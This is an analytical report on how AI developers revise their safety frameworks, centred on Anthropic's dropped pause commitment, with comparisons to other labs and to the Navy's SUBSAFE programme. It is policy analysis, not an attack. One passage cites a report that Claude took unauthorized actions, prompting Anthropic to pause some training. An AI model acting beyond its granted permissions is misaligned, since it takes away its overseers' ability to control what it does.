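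Karnofsky also said there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had would have meant a pause or slowdown. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result, but he felt the pressure. A commitment to pause protects people only if the company doesn't weaken the tests that would trigger it.

Another difficulty was that nobody could tell when a model had become dangerous. By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show that the risk of its models helping with biological weapons was low, so it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards. Nine months later, after a laboratory trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Under the original plan, crossing a threshold would produce alarming evidence that would persuade governments and other companies to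 act. Karnofsky feared that a company that paused inside the zone would seem to be raising a false alarm.

These are good criticisms of the old policy, but they support different remedies. If a company keeps moving the threshold at which it must pause, it could have outside reviewers judge whether the threshold has been reached, or it could drop the commitment to pause. Anthropic mostly chose the second remedy. A company that no longer faces a pause will probably report risks more honestly, but people will still be exposed to those risks. The new policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

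### What the critics objected to

Habryka thinks the old RSP was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but he objects to what employees had told people about it. He says they assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect the weights from state-backed hackers.

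In one public exchange, a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy properly. After version 3.0, he explained that he had been describing the conditions the policy set and had not claimed that they would never change. Habryka answers that the conditions were never clear, because pausing ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. Hubinger's defence is a fair reading of his own words, but his original reply would have given the wrong answer to a reader who wanted to know whether the company would ever really stop.

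Thomas, who supports the new policy, accepts much of this. He writes that the company's early text and many employees' statements, including his own, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, asked when staff had learned that the promises depended on a favourable environment, since the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when conditions are difficult. Thomas replied that there had been no single moment. Staff could read early discussion of something like version 3 from January 2025, more than a year before the public heard of it.

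Mowshowitz also objects that version 3.0 no longer requires the company to wait for a rival's lapse, and that the company is prepared to reach the danger first and add a lot to it. He expects "you should see the other guy" to work as an excuse for almost any release. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, liked the new emphasis on transparency but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger could rise gradually without a threshold that forces a halt or a single moment that sets off an alarm.

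Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, at first opposed the change but became more favourable as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and invoke the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought the company was likely to pause. They valued the Risk Reports because no other developer explained its decisions about internal models in a structured way, and they noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in use. But they thought Anthropic was now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might copy the weaker promises without the reports. They suggested promises Anthropic could easily have kept on its own, such as a minimum budget for the Roadmap's goals. They also argued that if the problem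 really is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it was.

### When does one company's pause reduce the risk?

Most of this dispute depends on a claim about what rivals would do. Suppose two developers, the fairly careful Larch and the less careful Bramble, are both about to finish a dangerous model. Larch's model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and Bramble's has a 6% chance, so the total risk is about 8%. Larch can pause until it has safeguards that remove its own 2%. Whether the pause makes the world safer depends on what Bramble does.

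| What happens | Risk from Larch | Risk from Bramble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch does not pause | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Larch pauses and Bramble carries on as before | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Larch pauses, and Bramble wins its customers and no longer has to match its safeguards | 0% | 9% | 9% |
| Larch pauses, and Bramble feels less hurried and tests for longer | 0% | 5% | 5% |

A pause backfires only if it increases the risk from rivals by more than it reduces the risk from the developer. Larch therefore has to show that its absence would make Bramble considerably more dangerous. If Bramble would simply keep going as before, a pause by Larch still lowers the total risk from 8% to 6%.

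*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which a successful company that takes safety seriously puts pressure on others to copy it. Amodei asks each new recruit who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost without fail, he says, those companies take more interest in the practice once a few recruits have done so. He sees similar effects among customers and in the press. If this is right, a company in Larch's position holds down its rivals' risk by staying in business, and a long pause would remove that pressure.

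OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like the RSP within months of it, which is some evidence for the race to the top. But Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, which increases the risk from rivals. In a second article, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, his critic Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws other companies into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. Amodei also accepts that a company in second place can still set an example, though a weaker one. If so, Larch could fall back a few months without losing all of its influence.

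Larch's own risk matters as much as Bramble's reaction. If Larch's model had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, Bramble's risk would have to rise from 6% to more than 16% before a pause did any harm. The argument from competition is therefore weakest for the most dangerous models, the ones the pause commitment was for. Version 2 accounted for this with an assumption that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. Version 3.0 requires the company to discuss the point in a Risk Report but sets no limit on that addition.

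A pause might also change what governments do. Suppose Bramble would react badly, so that a pause on its own raises the total risk from 8% to 9%. Suppose also that, with probability *p*, the pause alarms the government into imposing strong safeguards on both companies, which would cut the total to 1%. The expected risk, in percent, is then 9(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 9 − 8*p*. With these figures, Larch should pause if it thinks the chance of setting off regulation is more than one in eight, because the expected risk is then below 8%. Williams and Freund believed that a pause could have been a credible signal of this kind. Karnofsky thought that in the politics of early 2026 it would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its rivals raise money.

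Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's situation is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because some of its rivals would see anyone's pause as an opportunity and don't want to stop at all. If Larch and Bramble were in a prisoner's dilemma, both would be better off if both stopped, but neither would dare to stop first. A binding agreement would solve that. By June 2026 Anthropic was arguing that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in different countries to stop together and check on one another. It warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

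Nobody has measured how rivals respond to a pause, so both sides are relying on judgement. Every developer except the most reckless can also make the argument, because each can point to another that is worse. Bramble, for example, can point to a third company.

### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

Anthropic soon faced a test of a different commitment. It had worked closely with the American military, and in July 2025 a defence contract made Claude the first frontier model authorised for the government's classified networks. According to Fudan University, the company's two main restrictions on this work barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and building it into fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted both removed. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that threatens a company's business with military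 contractors as well as with the armed forces.

The restrictions were themselves safety measures that permitted deployment, since they made it easier for a company with Anthropic's principles to sell to the military. Fudan's researchers describe them as part of a protective layer around the collaboration. The restrictions held, though a sceptic could have expected them to give way once the contract was valuable enough. Anthropic also did not act on the argument from competition, which would have applied here too because the Pentagon could buy from a less scrupulous supplier.

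One likely reason is that the restrictions were much easier to apply. Anyone can tell whether a contract permits autonomous weapons, but the company could not say whether its models had crossed a biological threshold. Anthropic also lost only some customers by refusing, while it could have lost its place in the industry by pausing for several years. Mowshowitz credited the company for refusing, and concluded that he had more hope of an AI developer taking a stand now than of it keeping a promise to take one later.

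### A threshold met and a training run delayed

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic's February Risk Report overlooked how much AI could speed up AI research before automating it completely. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe that the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. In November, after seeing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration.

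The two figures measure different things. A laboratory can double its rate of improvement without doubling the speed of its research, for example by buying more computers. The episode still counts in favour of the new system, because the company published a claim and then let outsiders check it. It also shows how much the company's account alone could have misled a reader.

On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The threshold was much the same as the old policy's highest threshold for AI research, which the company had treated as the point where progress doubles. Under version 2.2, the declaration would have required Anthropic either to have security that Karnofsky thought it could not reach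 without a pause or to invoke the escape clause. Under version 3, it led mainly to Roadmap goals and stricter conditions for outside review.

Critics can point out that Anthropic removed the automatic pause nine months before it would have applied. Karnofsky's supporters can reply that the company declared the threshold met on the basis of forecasts alone, when it could have waited, and that it might never have done so if the declaration had triggered a pause. The securities filing makes the supporters' argument less certain, because a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose what it expects.

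On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that called the company "not a safe AI company". The statement's organisers objected that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited its decision to drop the pause commitment. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The number of signatories shows how much trust the company had lost, but not whether a unilateral pause would have reduced the risk.

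By then Anthropic had already slowed down once. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set researchers who normally train models to work on safeguards. The teams could return to their old jobs only when they met set security criteria. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive then argued that the whole industry should slow down and said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. He added that pausing had made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. This is hard to reconcile with the promise his company made that year, although a pause to finish a particular safeguard has an obvious use.

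Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it announced that it was putting off pretraining for its next model. The work had been due to start in November and will now start in January at the earliest, a delay of six weeks or more that gives staff time to protect the weights better and work on the model's alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Eadicicco reports that, besides pausing general releases, the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale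 research continued.

Anthropic decided that its safeguards were not good enough for the next model and stopped until they were, which is very close to what the 2023 policy would have required. Amodei also called for a law that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would apply the old pause commitment to everyone, which is consistent with the company's claim that it objected only to being the only one bound.

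Lifland (2026) and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would put back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the research behind them continues. They thought their model somewhat underestimated the effect. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if the company kept it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Lifland's group wants a much longer slowdown under an agreement with China. But the delay was mainly meant to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment, and six weeks of work by a hundred engineers could help with that even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

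Others doubted that there had been much of a pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the day training began. In an October filing, the company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors, and it released new models in September and on 9 November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic would have been refining existing models at that point in its cycle anyway. Another replied that faking such a public announcement would be so egregious that an employee would expose it. Tech Trenches accepts that the October filing makes an outright invention unlikely, because a false statement there could have legal consequences, but the filing can't show that safety was the only reason the date moved.

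### Is this erosion?

Two of the four conditions for erosion clearly hold. The original commitment barred Anthropic from training or deploying models with inadequate safeguards, to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Anthropic could revise the policy, but the rule applied until it did. The company also adopted the ASL-3 safeguards so that it could release models while keeping the commitment. The two disputed conditions are whether Anthropic has since gone ahead where the commitment required it to stop, citing its safety measures as the reason, and whether any evidence supports the change.

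The strongest case for erosion rests on the sequence of events. Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before a release that depended on the change. It removed a research threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out having crossed that threshold. It then replaced a limit on its actions with a duty to report on them. Nine months later, it met the remaining research threshold and continued its research. On this account, the Risk Report now takes the place of the safeguards, because the company can proceed with a dangerous model once it has described the danger and the right people have approved the description.

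Someone who thinks the revision was justified would answer that Anthropic learned in two and a half years that thresholds were ambiguous, that distant requirements distorted its judgement, and that reachable goals produced better safeguards than unreachable ones. It also published its reasons and kept every protection already in use. But nearly all of this is evidence about how well the policy worked. It doesn't show that the risk stays acceptable when the company goes ahead without the required safeguards, which is what Anthropic would have wanted to know in 2023. The 2023 text made an exception for a reckless rival, but only in an extreme emergency.

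The argument that Anthropic breached its commitment rests on what employees told people like Habryka. If senior staff said that the policy bound the company, and others relied on that, then withdrawing the commitment wronged them regardless of what the text allowed. This argument is persuasive about those conversations but weaker about the policy itself, because Anthropic announced the change openly before it had done anything the old text prohibited.

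Anthropic's main decision, to drop the pause commitment, best fits abandonment under competition. The company said that it could not stop while competitors continued, and it did not claim that its safeguards had made stopping unnecessary. To count as erosion, the decision would have to rest on those safeguards as its stated reason. Competition doesn't yet justify the change either, because the company has argued but not shown that pausing alone would raise the total risk. The May 2025 narrowing of the security standard is a better candidate for erosion, because the company made the standard easier to meet and then relied on its safeguards to permit a release. Its argument that insiders added little to the risk may still have been correct.

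The delay of November 2026 weakens the prediction that a company without a pause commitment would never pause. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period to its own significant disadvantage. The six-week delay goes only a small way toward meeting that standard. Amodei has also said that if the company came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz asks how Amodei would find out. The 2023 policy at least began to answer that question by naming capability levels and the safeguards each required. In January, Anthropic will decide for itself whether its security and alignment are good enough to start training.

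## How commitments have changed across AI developers

Anthropic's revisions to its safety framework have caused the most argument, but other AI developers have revised theirs too. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to collect every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and any explanations the companies published for their revisions. By September 2026, only seven had published more than one version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, four of them xAI's, and coded 710 commitments.

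### What counts as a change, and as announcing it

Zhu treated a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds, how much the company discloses, or what follows from a result. For example, Microsoft made a material change when it replaced a promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months with a promise to do so at least every twelve months. Replacing "will" with "may" is also material, but renumbering a section is not.

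For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of the change. Suppose the imaginary developer Larch lowers the pass mark for its filters from 95 to 80. If it writes "we have lowered the pass mark", it has announced the change. If it writes "we have updated our filter standard", it has partly announced the change, because readers learn that the standard moved but not in which direction. If it doesn't mention filters, the change is silent. The strict rate of unannounced change includes both partly announced and silent changes, while the lenient rate includes only silent ones.

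Anthropic made 86 material changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy when it moved from version 2.2 to version 3.0. It fully announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The share not fully announced (the strict rate) is therefore 58/86, or 0.67, and the share not announced at all (the lenient rate) is 27/86, or 0.31. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words explaining the new policy and covered the end of the pause commitment at length, but did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also gave the schedule for its new Risk Reports without saying that it had removed an older rule requiring a full assessment after a large enough jump in a model's performance.

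Anthropic's original promise to pause or delay had already changed once without a clear announcement. Under version 2.0 of its policy, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The policy still provided for a pause in training stronger models. Zhu found nothing in Anthropic's changelog that identified this change to the original promise.

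For eight of the twelve pairs, the company gave some account of the changes. In those eight, companies failed to clearly announce 252 of 392 material changes (64%), including 118 (30% of the total) that they made silently. Longer explanations did little to help, but redlines (copies of the new text with every edit marked) worked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0.

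### Three weakenings for every strengthening

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Calculations from Zhu's table also show that companies kept about 43% of the 536 commitments in the earlier versions essentially unchanged, strengthened about 14%, and weakened, removed or moved the other 43%.

Companies were also less open about weakening their commitments. By the strict standard, they left 70% of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient standard the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. So companies left weakenings out entirely about as often as strengthenings, but described them more vaguely. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling, since an organisation that wants to look responsible will talk more about what it adds than what it loosens. But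 Zhu accepts that a vague changelog is weak evidence of a wish to hide anything, because its writers may simply be proud of the new parts.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 entirely new commitments, which Zhu counted separately. Counting them all as strengthenings would reduce the share of weakenings to 48% (230 of 479 changes). That would overstate the strengthening, since a new commitment may only require a company to write a report, but it shows that we can't tell from the count whether the frameworks have become weaker overall. The count also gives every change the same weight, so dropping a promise to pause counts as much as holding a meeting half as often.

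No human besides Zhu coded the changes independently. The checks relied on language models, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is a slight weakness because the study covers Anthropic. The models' codes mostly matched Zhu's on the direction of change, but matched less often on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate barely moved. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them is therefore much better supported than any exact figure for how often companies left changes unannounced.

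The study also measures only what companies wrote. A company can weaken a written commitment without changing what it does, or stop following one it has left in place, so counting weakened commitments can't show how often erosion occurs.

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI

The totals hide large differences between revisions, including two by the same company:

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | New | Not clearly announced |
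|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account published |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Until September 2025, a model crossed it if it could make, or had made, AI progress "substantially" faster than in 2020–2024, with "2x" as an example. Version 3.0 replaced the figure and the dates with "historical rates", and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. If "historical" comes to include more recent years and progress in those years was faster, the threshold will rise. For example, if AI advanced by 10 units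 a year in 2020–2024 and by 15 a year since, doubling the 2020–2024 rate would mean reaching 20 units a year, while doubling an average that included the later years would require more than 20.

The old threshold wasn't very precise either, since "2x" was only an example. The removal of "can" may matter more, though it is less noticeable. The old wording covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up research this much, but the new wording covers only one that "has been used" to do so. A company could therefore have a model capable of doubling the pace of research and not cross the new threshold until it had used the model that way.

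Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, by contrast, strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. This is evidence against the idea that frameworks only get looser. The company clearly announced eight of the changes that strengthened commitments, but none of those that weakened them.

OpenAI weakened almost every existing commitment that it changed in April 2025. One new clause lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a system with high or critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI listed this clause in its changelog but did not mention that it had narrowed an earlier promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to outside evaluation at its own discretion.

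Several companies now have clauses that let them adjust their safety commitments in response to what rivals do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. Suppose two companies, Larch and Bramble, both require filters that stop 95% of attacks, and Bramble then releases a model whose filters stop 85%. Larch invokes its clause and lowers its requirement to 85%. If a third company releases a model at 75%, both can lower their requirements again, without any new evidence that weaker filters are safe. Protecting careful companies from careless rivals is a fair reason to have such a clause, but it doesn't justify omitting a lower limit.

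In April 2026, Meta changed its rule for models it rates high-risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and said so plainly in its changelog. This looks very much like the start of erosion, since safety measures now permit what the commitment used to rule out. But the old policy also required staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level, so it may always have allowed release afterwards. The new policy requires strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack. If Meta releases a high-risk model, the quality of that evidence will determine whether the release counts as erosion.

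Meta was less open about a change it made in March 2025. It replaced the file containing its framework without changing the version number, so anyone who had saved the original would have had no reason to check for a new one. The original covered models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, whereas the replacement covered only models that exceed them.

xAI has published five versions of its framework, counting two drafts, and Zhu found no account of any revision. In August 2025 the company dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances became "may notify". In June 2026 it removed its one numerical standard for release, which required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. That was hardly a demanding standard, since a model that lied 49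 times in 100 would have passed, but it was something an outsider could check.

Across all its revisions, 65% of xAI's changes to existing commitments weakened them. The figure was 94% for OpenAI's one revision, which came with a twelve-item changelog. So a company that says nothing about its changes isn't necessarily weakening its framework more than one that explains them.

### Why outsiders can't tell learning from retreat

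Stelling and colleagues, who work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from across the twelve would have scored 54%. The scores measure written commitments, and a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice.

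Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while the study was under way. Stelling and colleagues lowered several of the companies' scores but did not conclude that either company had become less careful. A company might shorten a public document while tightening its internal procedures, or drop a commitment because it turned out to be badly designed. Without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell whether a company revised its framework because it learned something or just because it wanted more freedom. Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's long public explanation of version 3.0 as proof that a company can explain its changes more fully. But by Zhu's figures, someone who read that explanation would still have missed, or only half understood, two-thirds of the changes.

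Even a complete list with reasons would not settle the matter. The ferry company could judge its new wind limit because its directors had said how many injuries they would accept. All twelve developers scored below 25% for defining the risk they will tolerate in terms that outsiders can check. Most use words such as "severe" or "acceptable". When such a company loosens a safeguard, outsiders cannot compare the new level of risk with the one it originally accepted. The company's own staff may also find this hard because the standard is so vague.

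### Promises nobody rewrote

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Nobody rewrote these commitments, so they can instead be used to test whether companies do what they said they would. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 specific points and gave each company one mark for every point on which it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024.

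OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The average across all sixteen companies was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

A score of zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. High scores can also be misleading: fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but several of them made no models that produce either.

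The results also can't show what difference the promises made. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies, but they may have been doing most of these things anyway. The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the erosion claim. It does show that the public can't always tell whether companies are keeping a promise, even when its wording stays the same.

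### What companies owe when they revise a framework

California, the European Union and the White House have each asked AI developers for safety commitments, but they ask for very different things when a developer changes its framework:

| Source of the duty | Who must receive the new text | What explanation the company owes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public | A justification for any material modification | 30 days |
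| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | A changelog describing how and why the framework changed | Five business days after the company confirms the update |
| White House accord | Nobody | None | None |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, but it does not define a "material modification". It also does not require a company to list its changes or show that the risk is still acceptable. A company can drop ten commitments, publish the new text and give one general reason for all of them. It can also put the changes into effect up to a month before explaining them. Fines for breaking a framework can reach $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

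Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) agree to reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework no longer works, for instance after a serious incident or when a safeguard becomes less effective. Each assessment must include any cases in which the company did not follow its framework, and explain why. These requirements encourage companies to revise their frameworks in response to safety information, but don't stop them from revising for other reasons too.

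The drawback is that the public sees much less than the AI Office, which gets the unredacted framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories have to publish only summarised versions, and only "as necessary". The Code is also voluntary, and following it is one way for a company to show that it complies with EU law.

The White House accord on audits and internal controls creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies that signed it did not commit to announcing or justifying changes to their frameworks. In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". A company that lowers its standard before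 an audit may therefore pass because its controls meet the new standard. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare the current framework with earlier ones.

A legal minimum can also weaken a voluntary promise that goes beyond it. Microsoft cut how often it would discuss improvements to its framework from twice a year to once a year, which it described as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". California and the EU both require a yearly review. One small change doesn't establish a trend, but companies have a reason to lower their promises to the legal minimum, since they can now be fined in California for breaking them.

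There is no sign yet that the California law has made revisions easier to follow. Zhu found that companies failed to clearly announce 60% of changes in the three revisions made before the law took effect in January 2026 and 67% in the five made afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had an effect. Zhu found no published justification for xAI's June 2026 revision, and whether the law required one depends on what "material" means.

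Even a company that lists its changes can make them hard to check. The itemised changelog in Anthropic's separate compliance framework records that the company revised its threshold for automated AI research in June 2026 and again in July. But Anthropic has withdrawn the framework's earlier versions, so readers can't compare them to see whether the threshold became stricter or looser.

Zhu proposes that the law should require developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take companies very little work, because they know what they have edited. People would then know which changes to ask about, though not whether those changes were justified. In Europe, the AI Office could start without a new law, since it already receives each new version and can compare it with the last.

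## The conditions for erosion, tested on commitments that held

The commitments that failed have enough in common to suggest a general argument. Someone who thinks that safety measures tend to erode the commitments behind them could put it like this:

1. An organisation adopts a safety measure partly because the measure permits an activity it wants.
2. The people who gain from the activity judge whether the measure is good enough, and they can revise it.
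3. It is easier to show that staff carried out the measure than that it achieved its purpose.
4. The pressure to loosen the measure is stronger than the pressure to tighten it.

The conclusion is that the measure tends to weaken, and that people come to treat having it as the same thing as keeping the commitment.

A standard can erode even when the pressure to lower it is only slightly stronger than the pressure to raise it. Suppose the imaginary developer Larch reviews the pass mark for its filters 20 times, moving it by one point each time, and lowers it 60% of the time. On average it lowers the mark 12 times and raises it eight times, so a standard of 95 attacks stopped in 100 falls to 91. The filters may now let through nine attacks in 100 instead of five, while Larch's records still show that every model passed.

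Each premise has a good objection. Almost every safety device permits some activity. Railways fit strong brakes so that trains can run fast, and nobody thinks the brakes have eroded a commitment to safe travel. Wanting permission can even improve a safety measure, because a company that can't sell its model until the filters work has a reason to pay for good ones. Wanting permission is dangerous mainly when the company could get it with bad filters.

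People who gain from an activity often suffer too if it goes wrong, and they usually know the system best. A ferry captain who misjudges the weather endangers himself as well as his passengers. Outsiders may know less and care less, like the Nimrod's independent adviser, who signed off the safety case without reading the reports. This objection is strong when the people deciding share the danger, but NASA's managers did not fly in the shuttle, and a company whose AI model caused a catastrophe would bear only a small part of the harm.

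For some purposes, evidence is easy to collect. A hospital makes surgeons scrub their hands to reduce infections, which it can count. Rare disasters are harder to measure, but many of them have frequent warning signs that someone can count instead.

Accidents, lawsuits and insurers also push organisations towards stricter rules, and Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened. But this pressure mostly comes after an accident, while costs and deadlines push towards looser rules every week. Regular small accidents remind an industry to keep its rules strict, but if the first serious accident could be a catastrophe, the pressure to tighten them may come too late.

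If the argument is sound, commitments should last longer where at least one of its premises is false. Two long-running safety programmes, one for submarines and one for airliners, provide a test.

### Submarines after the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the American nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. The exact cause is unknown, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to Congress, sets out the Navy's best explanation. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that were exposed to full sea pressure. At the last overhaul the shipyard had tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that this did not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent were substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. At least one probably burst. Salt spray then short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down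 the reactor, and ice probably blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive, and in June it created a certification programme called SUBSAFE. A submarine could return to its full depth only once certified, so this was a safety measure adopted to permit deployment. SUBSAFE deliberately covers only whether the submarine will keep water out and whether it can recover from flooding, leaving fire, weapons and the reactor to other programmes.

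Certification depends on signed records of each weld, test and part, which the Navy calls objective quality evidence. If a record is missing, the submarine gets no certificate, however good the work was. The shipyard therefore has to show that the submarine is safe, whereas the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had to show that the shuttle wasn't.

Three separate offices take part. A programme manager looks after cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the requirements and approves any departure from them, and a safety office audits the work. Sullivan told Congress that each can stop the certification until someone resolves the problem. Suppose a yard finds, the day before sea trials, that it has lost the test record for a valve. The programme manager will have to explain any delay, but only the technical authority, who doesn't answer for the schedule, can excuse the missing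 record.

This separation was the main reason the Columbia accident investigators held SUBSAFE up to NASA as a model. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA responded to Challenger by creating a headquarters safety office in July 1986. Its head had no direct authority over the rest of the agency, and safety staff elsewhere still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. The board found that NASA's requirements were as clearly written as the Navy's but much easier to waive. Six weeks before the accident, NASA's own staff had finished a comparison with the Navy, the *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), which listed the Navy's system of independent checks among the things the agency might adopt.

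The Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Sixty years after SUBSAFE began, a radio report by KALW (2023) still listed Scorpion as the only loss.

Some of the submarines lost early on were primitive, so the 18 years after the Second World War make a fairer comparison. The Navy lost three submarines in that period, and at the same rate it would have lost about ten more by 2023. If losses happen at random at a steady rate and ten are expected, the chance of one or none is e⁻¹⁰ × (1 + 10), or about 1 in 2,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the drop in losses, although better navigation and a smaller fleet must have contributed to it.

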